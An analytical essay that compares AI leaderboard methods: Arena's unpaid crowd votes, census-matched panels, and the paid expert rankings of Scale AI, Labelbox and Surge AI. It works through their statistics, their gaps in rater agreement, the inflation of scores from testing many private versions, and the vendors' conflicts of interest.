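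The question also combines reliability, transparency, ethics and safety. Someone who found one model more reliable and the other more cautious might reasonably call it a tie. Someone who couldn't judge might also choose a tie, because the form had no "can't tell" button. The 65% could include people who found both models safe, people who saw nothing relevant to safety and people who couldn't judge. Adding separate buttons for these answers would be an easy improvement.

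The ranking on trust and safety is unstable because there are so many ties. In HUMAINE's first release, xAI's Grok 3 led slightly. In the later paper, which used about 12% more comparisons and included one more model, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first.

Asking the public which chatbot seems safer after an everyday chat is a poor way to compare safety, however well the sample matches the census. Petrova and colleagues propose scenarios that raise sensitive subjects or ask for high-stakes advice. These would give people something to compare, though people might still need expert help to recognise dangerous advice. Arena has a similar gap, since Chiang and colleagues said their study focused on helpfulness and overlooked safety.

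Participants aged 18 to 34 judged 32% of comparisons a tie on task performance but only 9.7% a tie overall. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they preferred one model overall even though they thought both had done the task equally well. For people aged 55 and over, the figure is at least 26%. Ties on communication style were far less common than ties on task performance, at 17% to 20% in every age group, so style may often have decided the overall winner. Surge AI blames careless, unpaid visitors for rewarding style, but the study's participants, who were paid and had to hold a proper conversation, may have rewarded it too.

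Recruiting a representative panel does not make anyone check the facts. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations, but a panel that matches the census will include very few people who can spot a wrong dose. Post-stratification would not give their votes extra weight for being right.

### Representative of whom?

The census covers everyone, including people who never use AI. In a poll reported in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, about 35% of registered US voters had used ChatGPT in the past week. A ranking for chatbot users should perhaps reflect those users, who may differ from the general population in ways that affect the ranking. If older people use chatbots less, HUMAINE gives them more influence than their share of use would justify.

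Arena's crowd may be a better match for heavy users. Caoui points out that its visitors are probably power users, who account for a noticeable share of all use and whose tastes developers follow. A company choosing a coding assistant for its engineers would learn little from a panel that mirrors the electorate, because engineers on Showdown ranked coding models differently from everyone else. Letting people vote on Arena as often as they like also makes some sense here, because someone who asks a chatbot fifty questions a day has more at stake in the choice of model than someone who asks one a week.

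This defence was stronger when chatbots were new. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of research by OpenAI, describes the early users as disproportionately young, male, highly educated and focused on technology. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, its users had become far more varied, so a crowd of enthusiasts that resembled the typical user in 2023 would no longer do so.

Arena could find out how well its voters match today's AI users by asking a random sample of voters for their age, country, occupation and how often they use AI. Those who answered might differ from those who refused, but even rough figures would let Arena publish its ranking with and without reweighting to match AI users, as it already does with and without style control. If the order barely changed, the objection from Scale AI and Prolific would be much weaker.

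## Whether paid experts judge better than the crowd

Scale AI, Labelbox and Surge AI have built leaderboards judged by paid experts instead of the public. Experts who take their time ought to catch errors that Arena's visitors miss, as the graduate students in the 2024 comparison apparently did. But none of the three companies reports how often its experts agree with each other, and the expert ranking easiest to compare with Arena's puts most models in a similar order.

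### What the companies offer instead

The table compares four expert rankings, based on the companies' own descriptions. These come from Scale AI's *Coding* and *Instruction Following* (both part of the SEAL series, launched in 2024), Labelbox's announcement, and Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, which ranks models on how well they write.

| Ranking | Who judges | What they do | Agreement between judges | What outsiders can see |
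|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, coding | Programmers screened for experience, three per task | Run the code, answer four yes-or-no questions, compare two answers on a seven-point scale | Not reported | Method and scores |
| SEAL, instruction following | Trained annotators, three per task | Answer 12 yes-or-no questions, compare two answers on a seven-point scale | Not reported | Method and scores |
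| Labelbox | Experts from its own workforce, Alignerr | Rate and rank text, images, speech and video | Not reported | Outline of the method, scores |
| Hemingway-bench | Professional writers | Compare two anonymous answers, score eight further qualities | Not reported | Outline of the method, scores, six examples |

Scale AI's coding test shows how much work an expert ranking can take. Programmers wrote about 2,500 prompts without copying from public sites, and reviewers cut these to 1,000. Annotators had to compile and run any substantial code, and give written reasons for each fault they marked and for their overall preference. Two layers of reviewers then went through the ratings, and internal auditors checked a random 10% of tasks.

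Nobody obliges an Arena visitor to run the code before voting. Using three raters also helps, provided that they make their mistakes independently. If each picks the better answer 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The gain disappears if the same plausible but wrong explanation fools all three raters. Agreement figures would give some idea of how hard the raters found the task, and Scale AI has the data to calculate them. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe a trade-off between the number of raters per item and the number of items. With 3,000 judgements, a company can collect three opinions on each of 1,000 prompts or one on each of 3,000. Only the first option shows how much raters disagree, so Scale AI paid for that information but did not report it.

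The expert scores were also less precise than the numbered list makes them look. Scale AI's coding scores have margins of error of 22 to 38 points. Under the company's rule for ties, which resembles Arena's, the eight models listed second to ninth would all share second place.

Keeping such a ranking current is expensive. For instruction following, Scale AI compared every pair of models at least 50 times. Its final list has 19 models, or 171 pairs, so it needed at least 8,550 comparisons and 25,650 judgements. Adding a twentieth model would have taken 950 more comparisons and 2,850 judgements, not counting reviews. At launch, Scale AI said it aimed to refresh the leaderboards several times a year. It retired the instruction-following ranking in January 2025 and the coding one in March.

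Scale AI kept its prompts private so that developers couldn't train on them. However, a developer can log a prompt when Scale AI sends it to the developer's model, so by default Scale AI admitted a model only if its developer had not been exposed to the prompts before. It allowed exceptions for major launches. The final coding list includes several generations of models from OpenAI and Google, so Scale AI must have made exceptions or changed the prompts.

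Privacy also prevents outsiders from re-grading the answers. Scale AI said in 2024 that it planned to have trusted third parties review its work, but its accounts of these two rankings mention only internal auditors. Arena is more open, though not completely. It has released samples of its conversations and votes, and it publishes its past and present scores as a free data set.

### Labelbox's four ways to pick a winner

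Labelbox's experts write prompts as well as judge answers. For its complex-reasoning leaderboard, Labelbox asked specialists to write problems in subjects such as mathematics, physics and programming, including some too hard for any current model. For other leaderboards, the experts judge matters of taste, such as whether an image looks good.

Labelbox considers it a strength that it reports several measures for each model. In its image ranking, GPT Image 1 led on Elo and on TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. But GPT-4.1 came top slightly more often, in 60.14% of cases against 59.31%, which Labelbox takes as a sign of consistency. Labelbox would need about 27,000 ratings of each model to distinguish that gap of 0.83 percentage points clearly from chance, and it doesn't say how many it collected.

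Labelbox criticised Scale AI for updating SEAL too rarely, but Labelbox has also had difficulty keeping its own rankings current. According to a list it published in 2026, its image, video and speech rankings were last updated in June 2025, and its complex reasoning ranking in July 2025. Two newer tests were updated in March 2026.

### Professional writers as judges

Surge AI built Hemingway-bench to show how it thinks people should judge AI writing. The company says the judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, all with strong scores on its platform for both writing and evaluating writing. They had made more than 5,000 blind comparisons when Surge AI described the method. The prompts include bedtime stories, emails to landlords and verse in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. The judges score overall quality as well as traits such as truthfulness, coherence and humour.

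Surge AI advertises these evaluations with the words "Hours, Not Seconds", but it doesn't report how long the judges spent on a comparison.

The examples on the leaderboard show judges reading closely. One noticed that a break-up text promised the father plenty of time with his children, even though the mother was leaving them with him. Another pointed out that a losing story, at about 530 words, exceeded its 500-word limit.

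In another example, the judge seems to have overlooked length. Someone asked for a 30-second radio advertisement for a grocery delivery business. The winning script has about 100 spoken words, plus sound effects. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the words alone would take 40 seconds. The losing script has about 75 and would just fit. In explaining the choice, the judge praised the winner's jokes and didn't mention the running time. The judge may have considered the jokes more important, but an advertiser with a 30-second slot would have to cut the script.

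Surge AI also criticises EQ-Bench, a creative-writing leaderboard graded by an AI model. It says the AI grader agreed with its expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". As with the company's audit of Arena votes, readers can't compare that figure with how often the writers agree with each other. Surge AI evidently has some data on this, because it says that in one example several judges unanimously preferred a plain story about starting college to one crowded with metaphors, while the AI grader preferred the second story. It doesn't say how often its judges were unanimous.

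### When paid raters cut corners

The companies' argument assumes that people work carefully when they are paid and can lose the work. That assumption is often wrong for ordinary online jobs. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. From keystroke records and software that detects AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, researchers roughly halved the rate by asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste.

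Writing a summary is more tedious than choosing between two answers, so using a chatbot for it saves more effort. But the expert leaderboards also ask for written explanations, which raters could easily have a chatbot write. A rater who asks a chatbot to explain the verdict may well let it choose the winner too.

Expert work for labelling companies has had similar problems. *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* (2025), an Inc. magazine investigation, used internal documents about a project in which Scale AI was meant to supply Google with subject experts. The documents described contributors who lacked the right qualifications and submitted what staff called spam. Scale AI disputed the article's accuracy and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before work reached customers. Even by that account, Scale AI's initial vetting let in people whose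 work it later had to filter out. The project produced training data and was separate from SEAL, so it doesn't show that SEAL's ratings were bad.

### Errors by real experts

Qualified, careful experts still make mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale AI produced with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, consists of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence directly conflicted with 29% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent to search the scientific literature and had human experts check some of the results. The exam's organisers later reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%.

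The organisers' way of selecting questions probably magnified a smaller error rate. They kept questions that leading AI models had failed, and a model will nearly always fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models fail all of these but only 20% of the sound ones. The share of faulty questions among those the organisers keep is then:

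0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.21

So a 5% error rate among the experts becomes 21% in the finished exam. FutureHouse also noted that reviewers didn't have to fully verify a question's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

These questions are far harder than most chatbot prompts, and judging two answers is easier than writing a correct one, so an expert leaderboard shouldn't be expected to have an error rate of 18% or 29%. But Scale AI and Labelbox say they use prompts that challenge the best models, and even a specialist may need much longer than a few minutes to tell which answer to such a prompt is right.

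### Scale AI's test of GPT-5

In November 2025, Scale AI tested whether people judge models differently when told to evaluate them. Users of its Showdown ranking, who vote during ordinary chats, had placed OpenAI's GPT-5 surprisingly low, and Scale AI suspected that voting in this setting might be the reason. It asked annotators to write prompts designed to reveal differences between GPT-5 and twelve rivals, and then to choose between the answers.

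The annotators didn't like GPT-5 much either. The table shows how often it beat each rival, excluding ties, and the rival's rank among the 22 models then on Showdown.

| Rival | GPT-5's win rate | Rival's Showdown rank, no style control | Rival's Showdown rank, style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 8 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26% | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 1 | 12 |
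| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 31% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 34% | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35% | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 35% | 10 | 9 |
| o3 | 45% | 17 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 20 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 53% | 20 | 17 |

Scale AI gives the total as 846 comparisons, but its counts for the individual rivals add up to 918. The extra 72 might be ties, though Scale AI doesn't explain the difference. With 55 to 84 comparisons per rival, each win rate has a margin of error of 10 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5 clearly lost to nine rivals and was roughly level with o3, Maverick and o4-mini.

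The experiment shows that the preference was consistent across two settings. It doesn't show that the preferred answers were better, because Scale AI didn't compare them with an answer key. The same bias could have produced the same preference in both settings.

The annotators were told to measure capability, but there is some evidence that they shared the casual users' bias. The models that most often beat GPT-5 were mostly those that ranked highest on Showdown without style control. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.77, and it drops to 0.28 when the Showdown ranking includes style control. Much of the difference comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which annotators preferred to GPT-5 about three-quarters of the time. Scale AI had found two months earlier that the Gemini models wrote the longest answers. This evidence rests on only twelve rough win rates, so it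 can't settle the matter.

The two groups may have overlapped. Showdown's first voters came from Scale AI's annotation platform, and the company doesn't say where it found the people for this test, what their qualifications were, or whether they checked facts.

Correctness would have been easier to test on coding prompts. GPT-5 at medium effort ranked 16th on Showdown's coding prompts and 14th on other prompts. Scale AI acknowledges that OpenAI had tuned the model for coding by agents and through its programming interface, which Showdown's chats may not resemble. Running each model's code against tests would have shown whether users were rejecting code that worked.

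### Where writers and visitors agree

Hemingway-bench and Arena's creative-writing ranking cover the same subject, so they allow a rough comparison of professionals' judgments with the crowd's. Hemingway-bench listed 35 models in August 2026. Arena ranked 425 on 22 November, using 1,508,322 votes. Twelve models can be matched by name and have a published place on both lists. The table shows how each list orders them.

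| Model | Professional writers, August | Arena visitors, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Max | 9 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 12 |

If d is the difference between a model's two positions and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is:

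1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 34) / (12 × 143) = 0.88

The two groups agreed closely, though Surge AI describes them as opposites. Crowd voters and professional writers both ranked the released version of Llama 4 Maverick last. Surge AI's example of what careless voters reward was a different, customised version of the model.

Among the top six models, the correlation is only 0.54. Some of the matches are also uncertain because Arena tests several models at more than one level of reasoning effort. Using Arena's high-effort version of Claude Opus 4.7 lowers the correlation to 0.86 for all twelve models and 0.37 for the top six.

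Much of the disagreement near the top may be due to chance. On Hemingway-bench, the confidence intervals of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 all overlap, so the writers didn't clearly separate these four. They did clearly prefer Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Opus 4.5, while Arena places Claude Opus 4.5 just above Gemini 3 Flash.

A larger disagreement involves Grok 4.1 Fast, which Arena places above Kimi K2.5. The writers put Grok 78 points below, so on the usual Elo scale Kimi K2.5 would win 61% of comparisons between the two. Surge AI's judges complained that Grok relied on informality, stock situations and pop-culture references. Arena's visitors may have minded these less. The settings may also differ, since Arena's score is for a version of Kimi K2.5 labelled "Instant".

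Agreement across a wide range of models is fairly easy to achieve. The strongest of the twelve probably write better than the weakest in nearly every respect, so even voters who skim would tend to favour them. The 0.88 is therefore evidence that Arena can separate strong writers from weak ones, as the 2024 comparison also found, but it is little evidence of how closely visitors read. Both groups could also share a weakness that this figure wouldn't reveal.

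A lower correlation would not have shown that the crowd was wrong either, because the two groups judged answers to different prompts and may want different things from a story. In a fairer comparison, professional writers and the people who wrote the prompts would judge the same answers. A second panel of writers would also judge them, to show how closely experts agree with each other.

Surge AI's *Leaderboards* showed Hemingway-bench scores for twelve models in April 2026, and those models were in almost the same order in August, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Many of the same comparisons probably went into both versions, so the list can't substitute for a second panel.

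### How many visitors one expert is worth

A small expert panel can compete with a much larger crowd if the experts make fewer random mistakes. Suppose professional writers pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and Arena visitors 60%. For two closely matched models, these mistakes shrink the lead that writers report to 60% of its true size, and the lead that visitors report to 20%. Chance error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so to measure the lead equally well, visitors need this many times as many votes:

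(0.6 / 0.2)² = 9

Arena's creative-writing list averages about 7,100 votes per model. Hemingway-bench's margins of error are 15 to 30 points, which would take roughly 500 to 2,000 comparisons per model under Arena's method. If these invented accuracy rates were correct, the two rankings would be about equally precise, even though Arena has many more votes.

Surge AI could replace the invented rates with real ones by testing writers and ordinary users on pairs of answers where one has a known flaw, such as a character who sits in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. It would then count how often each group prefers the version without the flaw. Surge AI says casual users miss this kind of slip, but it doesn't report how often its own judges catch one.

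### When to ask an expert

Expert judges are most valuable when an answer can be wrong in ways the person asking can't see. A patient may find two explanations of a drug equally clear when only one gives a safe dose. For such questions, the expert's main job is to check the answer, as a programmer can by running the code or a lawyer can by looking up the cited case, and personal preference should matter little.

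Human preference is sometimes unnecessary because a question has a fixed answer. SEAL's mathematics ranking tested whether models got school-level problems right, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, while the other three SEAL rankings compared models' answers with one another. Human experts would still be useful for writing the problems and investigating disputed answers, as the errors in Humanity's Last Exam show.

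Experts can mislead on questions of taste. In one Hemingway-bench prompt, a parent whose child had been in hospital asked for a speech to thank the school's staff for sending gift cards. The parent wrote, "Really want to show emotion and gratitude". The judge rejected the more emotional speech as overly poetic for the occasion and chose a plainer one. Many professional writers would agree, but the parent and the staff might have preferred the more emotional one.

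Labelbox says in its announcement that raters should reflect the target audience. But in *Measure what matters*, which advertises its evaluation service, the company offers contests judged by "domain experts" and says the resulting ratings "reflect actual user preference". That will be true of a coding tool for programmers, but not necessarily of a chatbot for the public. Prolific's HUMAINE, which pays members of the public to judge, is better suited to evaluating such a chatbot.

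A single ranking can also hide differences within an audience. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that one Bradley–Terry score per model can systematically misrepresent users who want different things. If 60% of people prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, a model that writes plainly will rank first, and 40% of readers will get a recommendation that doesn't suit them. Replacing the crowd with professional writers would change whose taste prevails but wouldn't solve this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues instead use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to design leaderboards that account for such groups.

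Many prompts need both a paid expert and a crowd voter to judge the answers. If someone asks how to tell an employer about an illness, an expert could point out any legal errors in the two answers before that person chooses between them.

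## What the critics and Arena each sell

Surge AI, Scale AI, Prolific and Labelbox sell human judgements to AI developers, and Arena has sold them too since September 2025. The four companies pay their judges, while Arena gets its votes free from visitors. The companies are therefore criticising a cheaper competitor, and Arena is defending its main asset when it replies.

### Paid raters and unpaid visitors

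A labelling company charges a developer for a job and pays its raters out of the fee. According to Sacra, Scale AI built its workforce by paying per task, and Mercor charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade answers. Arena charges customers by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. At Prolific's pay rates, the votes Arena had collected by June 2026 would have cost more than Arena now earns in a year.

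The two kinds of company are hard to compare by revenue. Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters* points out that labelling companies often count the money they pass on to contractors as revenue. If a firm with $1 billion in revenue pays 60% of it to raters, it has $400 million left for everything else. Arena has other costs, such as running the site, but it keeps the share that would have gone to raters.

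Arena can't replace a labelling company for every job. A developer that needs 500 worked answers on tax law has to pay people to write them. But a developer that only wants to know which of two versions of a chatbot people prefer can use either Arena or a labelling company. The labelling companies would lose some of that work if developers decided Arena's votes were good enough.

Arena sells a paid service, AI Evaluations, which gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors. The service's annualised revenue was $30 million by January 2026 and $100 million by June. These figures project sales from a short recent period over a full year. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledged the income depends on use and isn't recurring, so it could fall quickly if developers ran fewer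 tests.

Investors have put at least $450 million into Arena. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a $100 million round in May 2025 and a $150 million round in January 2026 that valued the company at $1.7 billion. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). IT之家 reported the same figures.

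The public financial data on the critics is older. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI's revenue had passed $1 billion in 2024, ahead of Scale AI's $870 million. Labelbox raised $110 million in January 2022 and Prolific raised $32 million in July 2023, but funding rounds that old are a poor guide to either company's current sales.

### Ranking customers and owners

All five companies sell to AI developers and also rank AI models, so each may be ranking its own customers' work. Surge AI certainly does, since the Lenny's Podcast episode with its founder, Edwin Chen, introduced it as the company "training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini", and its Hemingway-bench ranking covers all three model families. In the earlier comparison of twelve models, Surge AI's writers gave the top six places to models from Anthropic and Google. Arena's visitors chose the same six, so favouritism isn't needed to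 explain the result.

Scale AI ranks models made by Meta, which owns part of the company. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, in a deal that valued Scale AI at about $29 billion, and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to stop using it. Scale AI therefore had a reason to rank Meta's models highly, but when it launched its Showdown ranking three months later, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last of 13.

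Arena has similar ties. It supports itself by selling evaluations to "enterprises, model labs, and developers", according to its *FAQ*. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, which led its October funding round, also have stakes in companies that Arena ranks. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025. There is no evidence that either firm has influenced the ranking, but each would gain if a company it partly owns came first.

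Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that favouritism would hurt Arena's business, because developers pay for the same voting system that produces the public ranking. If they suspected that customers got better treatment, they would all value the results less. This gives Arena a real reason to stay neutral, but only if outsiders can detect favouritism. Credit rating agencies also depended on their reputation while taking fees from the banks whose products they graded, yet before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed.

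### Many private versions, one public score

The most detailed evidence that Arena treated developers unequally came from another interested party. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, and the others came from universities and a non-profit institute. The project began after Cohere noticed that one of its models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its competitors.

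The researchers found that some developers tested many versions of a model on Arena under codenames and released only one. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 in the image ranking. The researchers identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, so a few attributions may be wrong. In its reply, Arena doesn't dispute the count of 27.

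Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are identical. Each score is the model's true strength plus some luck, and the highest score is usually one that had good luck. The typical size of that luck is called the standard error, and the best of ten identical versions will on average score 1.54 standard errors too high. The standard error is about 11 points on Arena's scale with 1,000 votes per version, and about 6 with 3,000.

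| Identical versions tested | Average excess of the best score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 × s | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 × s | 16 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 × s | 21 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 2.25 × s | 24 points | 14 points |

The 21 points from testing 27 versions would cover most of the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard.

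Singh and colleagues' summary of their simulation puts this gain at about 100 points for ten versions, but their text puts it at about 50 points for 20. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, because testing more versions can't lower the expected best score. In its reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table. It said the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores that produced the 100-point figure.

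Arena is right that the assumed spread in scores determines the answer. Picking the best of ten versions would add 100 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck would produce with thousands of votes. But developers test versions that really differ, which widens the spread, and Arena's low estimate seems to account for little more than luck.

Cohere tried both cases on the live site. It submitted two identical copies of a small image model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose which score to publish can take advantage of that noise. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097,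 with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version.

### When choosing the best version is a good thing

Arena's main defence is that the effect of luck disappears as new visitors vote after a model's release, because they have no reason to repeat the lucky results of the private test. Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions starts 21 points too high after 1,000 votes. If Arena keeps those votes and adds 4,000 new ones, the excess falls to about four points (21 × 1,000 / 5,000). This corrects the ranking, though perhaps only after the developer has announced it.

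New votes don't remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions. Arena says this part should remain, because helping developers find their best model benefits everyone. This is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful. But if length and formatting bias voters, as critics complain, a developer that tests 27 versions may simply find the one that best suits those biases.

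Suppose that the versions differ in two unrelated ways. Differences in quality change their scores by about 10 points (one standard deviation), and differences in appearance change them by about 20. Together these give a standard deviation of about 22 points:

√(10² + 20²) = 22.4

The best of 27 versions would then score about 45 points above average. Appearance accounts for 80% of the variance (400 of 500), so on average it would contribute about 36 of those points and quality would contribute nine. The full 45-point gain would also appear in votes cast after release, because the new voters would like the same appearance. Style control would remove only part of the gain.

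Private testing can therefore turn a mild bias among voters into a larger advantage for developers that test many versions. The labelling companies' main complaints don't cover this, because it depends on what developers do with the votes.

### Who appears in battles and who gets the data

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers' models appeared far more often than others'. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest daily share for a single model was 22% at xAI, 17.9% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka, a small startup.

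Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise, but doesn't by itself raise it, because Arena reweights the votes. It also gives the developer more data, since a developer that runs its own model can record every question the model receives. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%.

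Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. An earlier LMArena policy gave each of the top ten models a sampling weight of 3 and the best model from each of the top ten developers a weight of 1. A developer with several models near the top would therefore receive much more data than one with a single model further down, even if Arena applied the rule impartially.

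One of the sharpest disagreements was largely about which models count as open. Arena accused the researchers of putting open models' share at 8.8%, when its own statistics showed 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts models such as Llama and Gemma separately as open-weight. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To find out how much the data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model. Arena battles supplied none of the training examples for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. An AI judge then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

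| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objected, fairly, that no humans had voted in this test, so it couldn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. That gain remains unknown. However, past prompts should be useful to a developer because visitors often repeat old questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they saw in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the following month.

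They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions. If visitors start asking more questions in Russian, for example, a retired model that is good at Russian does not benefit.

### What Arena changed

Arena rejected the charge that it had a secret policy for favoured developers. LMSYS (2024) had published rules in March 2024 that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. Arena said any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity to test. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues reported only four for Cohere,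 all submitted for their experiment, but Arena's count included image models.

In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which is close to admitting that the old policy was unclear on this. Developers who hadn't asked might not have known it was allowed, and the researchers found no private tests by university groups.

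The promised wording appeared in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which also introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. Arena initially offered to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Under the latest version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks any anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This directly addresses the problem of lucky scores, although the policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

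Arena also tightened the rules for publishing a score before a model's release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and must make it available within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. These rules should prevent a repeat of the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick.

Arena did not adopt the researchers' two strongest proposals, which were to publish the score of every private version and to limit each developer to a small number, such as three at a time. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. The policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles will involve only public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

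In some respects the latest policy is vaguer than its predecessors. In April 2026 Arena gave "new and/or leading public models" as examples of models it showed more often. The latest version mentions only adjustments for user experience and the integrity of the leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the share of votes that Arena would release to the developer of an unreleased model to 20%, but the latest version gives no limit.

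The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the main findings but no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI in its abstract. It describes one developer that tested 27 private versions before releasing a model that ranked second.

### How each diagnosis matches a product

The labelling companies' criticisms differ in ways that closely match what they sell.

| Company | What it offers | What it criticises |
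|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Vetted, paid raters | Unpaid, careless voters |
| Scale AI in 2024 | Rankings by screened specialists | Voters with unverified expertise |
| Scale AI in 2025 | Votes from contributors with known backgrounds | Voters about whom little is known |
| Labelbox | A network of expert raters | Voters who aren't experts |
| Prolific | Samples matched to a population | Voters who chose themselves |
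| Arena | Votes from unpaid visitors | Paid raters without a real interest in the question |

When Scale AI launched its Showdown ranking, it presented unpaid voting as a sign of authenticity, much as Arena does. Surge AI, another labelling company, blames Arena's problems on the lack of pay, and each company's view suits its own ranking.

This doesn't prove that anyone is insincere. People who believe in expert judgement are more likely to start a company that sells it, so the belief may have come before the business. Chen worried about products that reward attention when he worked on social media, well before Surge AI and Arena were competitors.

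The match between each company's criticism and its product is more useful as a guide to what the company leaves out. Surge AI says little about whether its professional writers share the public's taste. Prolific doesn't claim that its panels can check medical facts. The agreement figures missing from the expert rankings are the ones most likely to embarrass a company that sells expert judgement. A reader who consulted only one critic would learn of one fault and one remedy, which that critic sells.

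### How much a motive should count

A competitor's motive is not evidence that its criticism is false, but the motive makes the criticism less informative, because the competitor might have made the same criticism even if it were false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that most Arena votes are careless. An independent researcher, who would say so 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, then says so. The claim is six times as likely if it is true, so the reader's estimate should rise to 86% (6/7). Now suppose the claim comes from a competitor that would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The estimate should rise only to 54%:

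0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to Arena's statements that its votes are reliable. In both cases, the company's word should count for little and its evidence for much more. Three features make an interested party's evidence more convincing:

- outsiders can examine the data;
- someone without the same interest has found the same thing;
- the result is awkward for the company that published it.

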